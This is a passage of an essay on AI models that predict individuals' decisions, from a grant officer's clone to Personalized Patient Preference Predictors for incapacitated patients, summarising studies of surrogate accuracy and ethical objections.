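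When patients can't decide for themselves, doctors in many countries follow the standard of substituted judgment, which means making the choice the patient would have made. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides this standard into a prediction of what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that it is right to act on that prediction. The moral claim is plausible for these patients because they can't decide. The project's owner can decide for herself, so a prediction of her decision is no substitute for it. This is true even if the prediction is perfect, just as a bank that knew exactly which loans its customers would sign for still could not sign for them.

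People can give permission in advance, though. One commenter suggested several partial copies of a person, each with something like a limited power of attorney, so the copy that shops can't settle a lawsuit. The officer could let her clone approve up to $2,000 for past grantees and draft refusals without sending them. Within those limits, accurate predictions are useful. The clone may also predict well what limits she would set, but she has to set them herself, or they won't restrain it.

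### Speed, scale and skill

The officer makes 400 decisions a year and hears how some projects went before she decides on the next ones. A clone of her working for many foundations might make 400,000. If each gets a tenth of them wrong, she makes 40 mistakes a year and the clone makes 40,000, many of them before the first project report arrives.

Her habits may also have different effects at that scale. When she declines a newcomer, the newcomer can try another foundation, but that won't help if the same clone decides there too. Applicants would also have a strong incentive to learn which phrases improve their chances. Her log doesn't show how she would handle any of this because she has never had so much influence, and she may not have a judgment about it to copy.

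Branwen hopes guardian angels could help people oversee very fast systems. Copies of politicians could hold an emergency debate at 4 a.m., and copies of military officials could supervine drones. He says this would work only if the copies don't overwhelm people with questions, or if people can catch up later and correct mistakes before events go too far. In a fast-moving war, neither may be possible, and the copy would then act alone in a situation unlike almost anything in the person's record.

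The person may also lack the skill that a task needs. Branwen tells of a great-aunt who no longer trusted herself to handle phone calls because of all the scams, and had her daughter screen them. This protects her because it relies on her daughter's judgment instead of her own. A model of how she used to answer the phone might be as easy to fool as she fears she is.

A faithful copy of the officer would assess a proposal for a medical trial as badly as she would, even if the underlying language model contained much more knowledge about trials. Branwen's division of labor solves part of this problem, since she could say which diseases matter most to her and leave the statistics to the model. But whether a trial is worth funding depends partly on what it could discover, so she can't set these priorities well without some understanding of trials. She may be good at knowing when to consult an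 expert, and a clone could learn that from her if the log shows when she did.

### Patients who can't be asked

Unlike the officer, who could always step in, some patients can't intervene in decisions made for them. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) begins with a 26-year-old woman who suffered severe brain damage after a cardiac arrest. Six months later she was in a persistent vegetative state and depended on a feeding tube. She had left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagreed about what she would have wanted.

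When a patient can't make a decision, doctors usually turn to a surrogate, often a relative, who is supposed to choose as the patient would. Researchers test surrogates by asking people who can still answer what they would choose in hypothetical scenarios, then asking their surrogates to predict the answers. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, report that surrogates were right about 68% of the time across 16 studies with 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs. Surrogates chosen by the patients were no more accurate than next of kin.

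Shalowitz and colleagues also tried a crude rule that uses no information about the individual. It predicts that patients want lifesaving treatment if they have at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards. In the same scenarios, which were mostly easier ones, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates 78.4%. Surrogates may still know things the rule misses, because the two may have been right about different patients.

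A study of stroke treatment, *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, gives more detail. Its 200 surrogates were right 76.5% of the time over four scenarios. Its counts for three of them show how well they would have done by always guessing the patients' most common answer:

| Choice | Surrogates | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| A clot-dissolving drug or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% |
| A procedure to remove the clot or the drug | 87% | 90.5% |
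| A standard randomized trial or the drug | 74% | 78.5% |

In all three, the surrogates would have been right more often if they had ignored what they knew about the patient.

Studies conflict on whether discussing a patient's wishes helps surrogates predict them. Shalowitz and colleagues found that such discussions had not made surrogates more accurate. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a later review, reports a median surrogate accuracy of 71% and includes a 1994 study in which prior discussions were associated with a 29% increase in accuracy.

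### The Personalized Patient Preference Predictor

Earp and colleagues propose fine-tuning a language model on material from the patient, such as emails, medical records, answers to questions about hypothetical treatments, and choices in games designed to reveal values. Relatives could add what they know. The model would predict which treatment the patient would want, how sure they would be, and how they would want others to make the decision, for example how much to involve the family.

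Early results are modest or hard to interpret. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) cites a prototype that was up to 70.6% accurate, about the same as human surrogates. Starke and Jox, two critics of the idea, helped develop the prototype, using somewhat different machine-learning methods.

*Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025) reported a higher rate of agreement in Singapore. Fifteen people told an agent based on GPT-4o what mattered to them, then decided whether they would want resuscitation in five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life. They agreed with the agent on 65 of 75 decisions (86.7%). Because the scenarios differed so much, a rule as crude as the one Shalowitz and colleagues used might also have done well.

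Asia Research News' *Speaking for patients who cannot speak for themselves* adds that participants made their own choice before they saw the agent's recommendation. In about 12% of cases, the agent disagreed with that choice and the participant then switched to its recommendation. If the 86.7% includes those cases, the agent matched only about three quarters of participants' first choices. Kenny Choo, who led the study, warns against treating the number as a measure of success, because it may partly reflect people going along with the agent. Participants disagreed with the agent about guilt toward their families, costs and the real odds of recovery.

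### Objections to predicting patients

In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Marchegiani (2026) argues against fine-tuning a model on a patient's records to predict their preferences. If the records contain relevant statements, the model is unnecessary, because the family and doctors should read those statements directly, with the date and context that fine-tuning strips away. A remark made in frustration ten years ago deserves less weight than a recent, considered one. If the records contain nothing relevant, the model is unhelpful, because it will fill the gap with what people in general tend to say, possibly in the patient's own style. Marchegiani therefore proposes a search tool that finds the patient's statements and shows them word for word.

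The best reply is that a person's choices can contain a pattern that no single statement expresses. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), small neural networks fitted to 20 of a person's moral choices predicted that person's other choices with 82% accuracy in one setting and 76% in another that allowed for indecision. Quoting the 20 choices would not have answered the new questions. But language models given the same examples in their prompts improved little or not at all, so the result is stronger evidence that an individual's choices can be predicted than that language models can predict them. Fine-tuning, which Earp and colleagues propose, might do better.

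A predictor could also cite its evidence. In an example from Earp and colleagues, it points to an email in which a man wrote that he would never want to live unable to communicate, as a friend's father did after a stroke. The family could then read the email and decide how much weight to give it.

Some critics object that respecting patients requires understanding why they wanted something, and that a machine can't do this. Earp and colleagues answer that nobody requires relatives to have this understanding. If Grandpa said last month that he would refuse treatment in a coma with little chance of recovery, his family can follow his wish without knowing his reasons.

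**Patients may not want anyone to predict their choices this way.** Someone might accept a prediction based on their medical records but not one based on their social media posts. Earp and colleagues would make the predictor voluntary and let people choose which sources it uses. They leave open what to do about patients who never gave consent. A preference for family involvement can also depend on what people know. In research that Earp and colleagues cite, only 21.8% of patients still gave it priority after learning that surrogates often don't know what patients want.

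Nobody can check a prediction of what an incapacitated patient would choose, because a patient who has died can't confirm it and one who recovers may have changed. Earp and colleagues suggest testing predictors on hypothetical choices by people who are still well, and on patients shortly before they lose the ability to decide.

A further problem with these tests is that Earp and colleagues don't always want to predict the patient's actual choice. If someone would refuse an injection only out of a morbid fear of needles, they want the predictor to follow that person's deeper values and recommend the injection. That is close to endorsed judgment. But the tests count a prediction as correct if it matches what the person says they would choose, so a predictor that overrode the fear would lose points. Someone also has to decide which refusals express fear and which express values, and a mistake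 could lead doctors to treat a patient who had good reasons to refuse.

**People may give the prediction too much weight.** *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making*, published in Bioethics Today, raises the concern that surrogates and doctors would feel morally or even legally bound to follow an accurate predictor, even if they believed something else was better for the patient. Earp and colleagues reply that families could decline to use it and would remain responsible for the decision. They concede that an optional tool might still put pressure on families, and want small, controlled trials first.

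Surrogates seem to want that control. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported the idea of a predictor, but a major theme was that surrogates should determine how treatment decisions are made. The other five would not use one because they decided by the patient's best interests, so even a perfect prediction of what the patient would choose would not have answered their question.

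The case for a predictor is stronger when a person has no surrogate. Six of the 15 people in Singapore could not name anyone they trusted to decide for them. Choo says that for a growing number of people, the alternative to AI is "nothing, or a stranger who has never met them". A predictor no more accurate than a relative could still help these people, but they would have nobody to notice its mistakes.

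Using the system before the patient fell ill would reduce many of these difficulties. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* now describes the project as a "patient co-pilot" that shows people which of their values conflict and how each affects a recommendation. The commentators Ballantyne and Style suggested that the predictor could draft someone's advance directive, the document that states which treatments they would want. The person could correct the draft while still able to, and signing it would turn the prediction into an instruction. They would have to read it carefully, since some of Choo's participants changed their minds after a single session with the agent.
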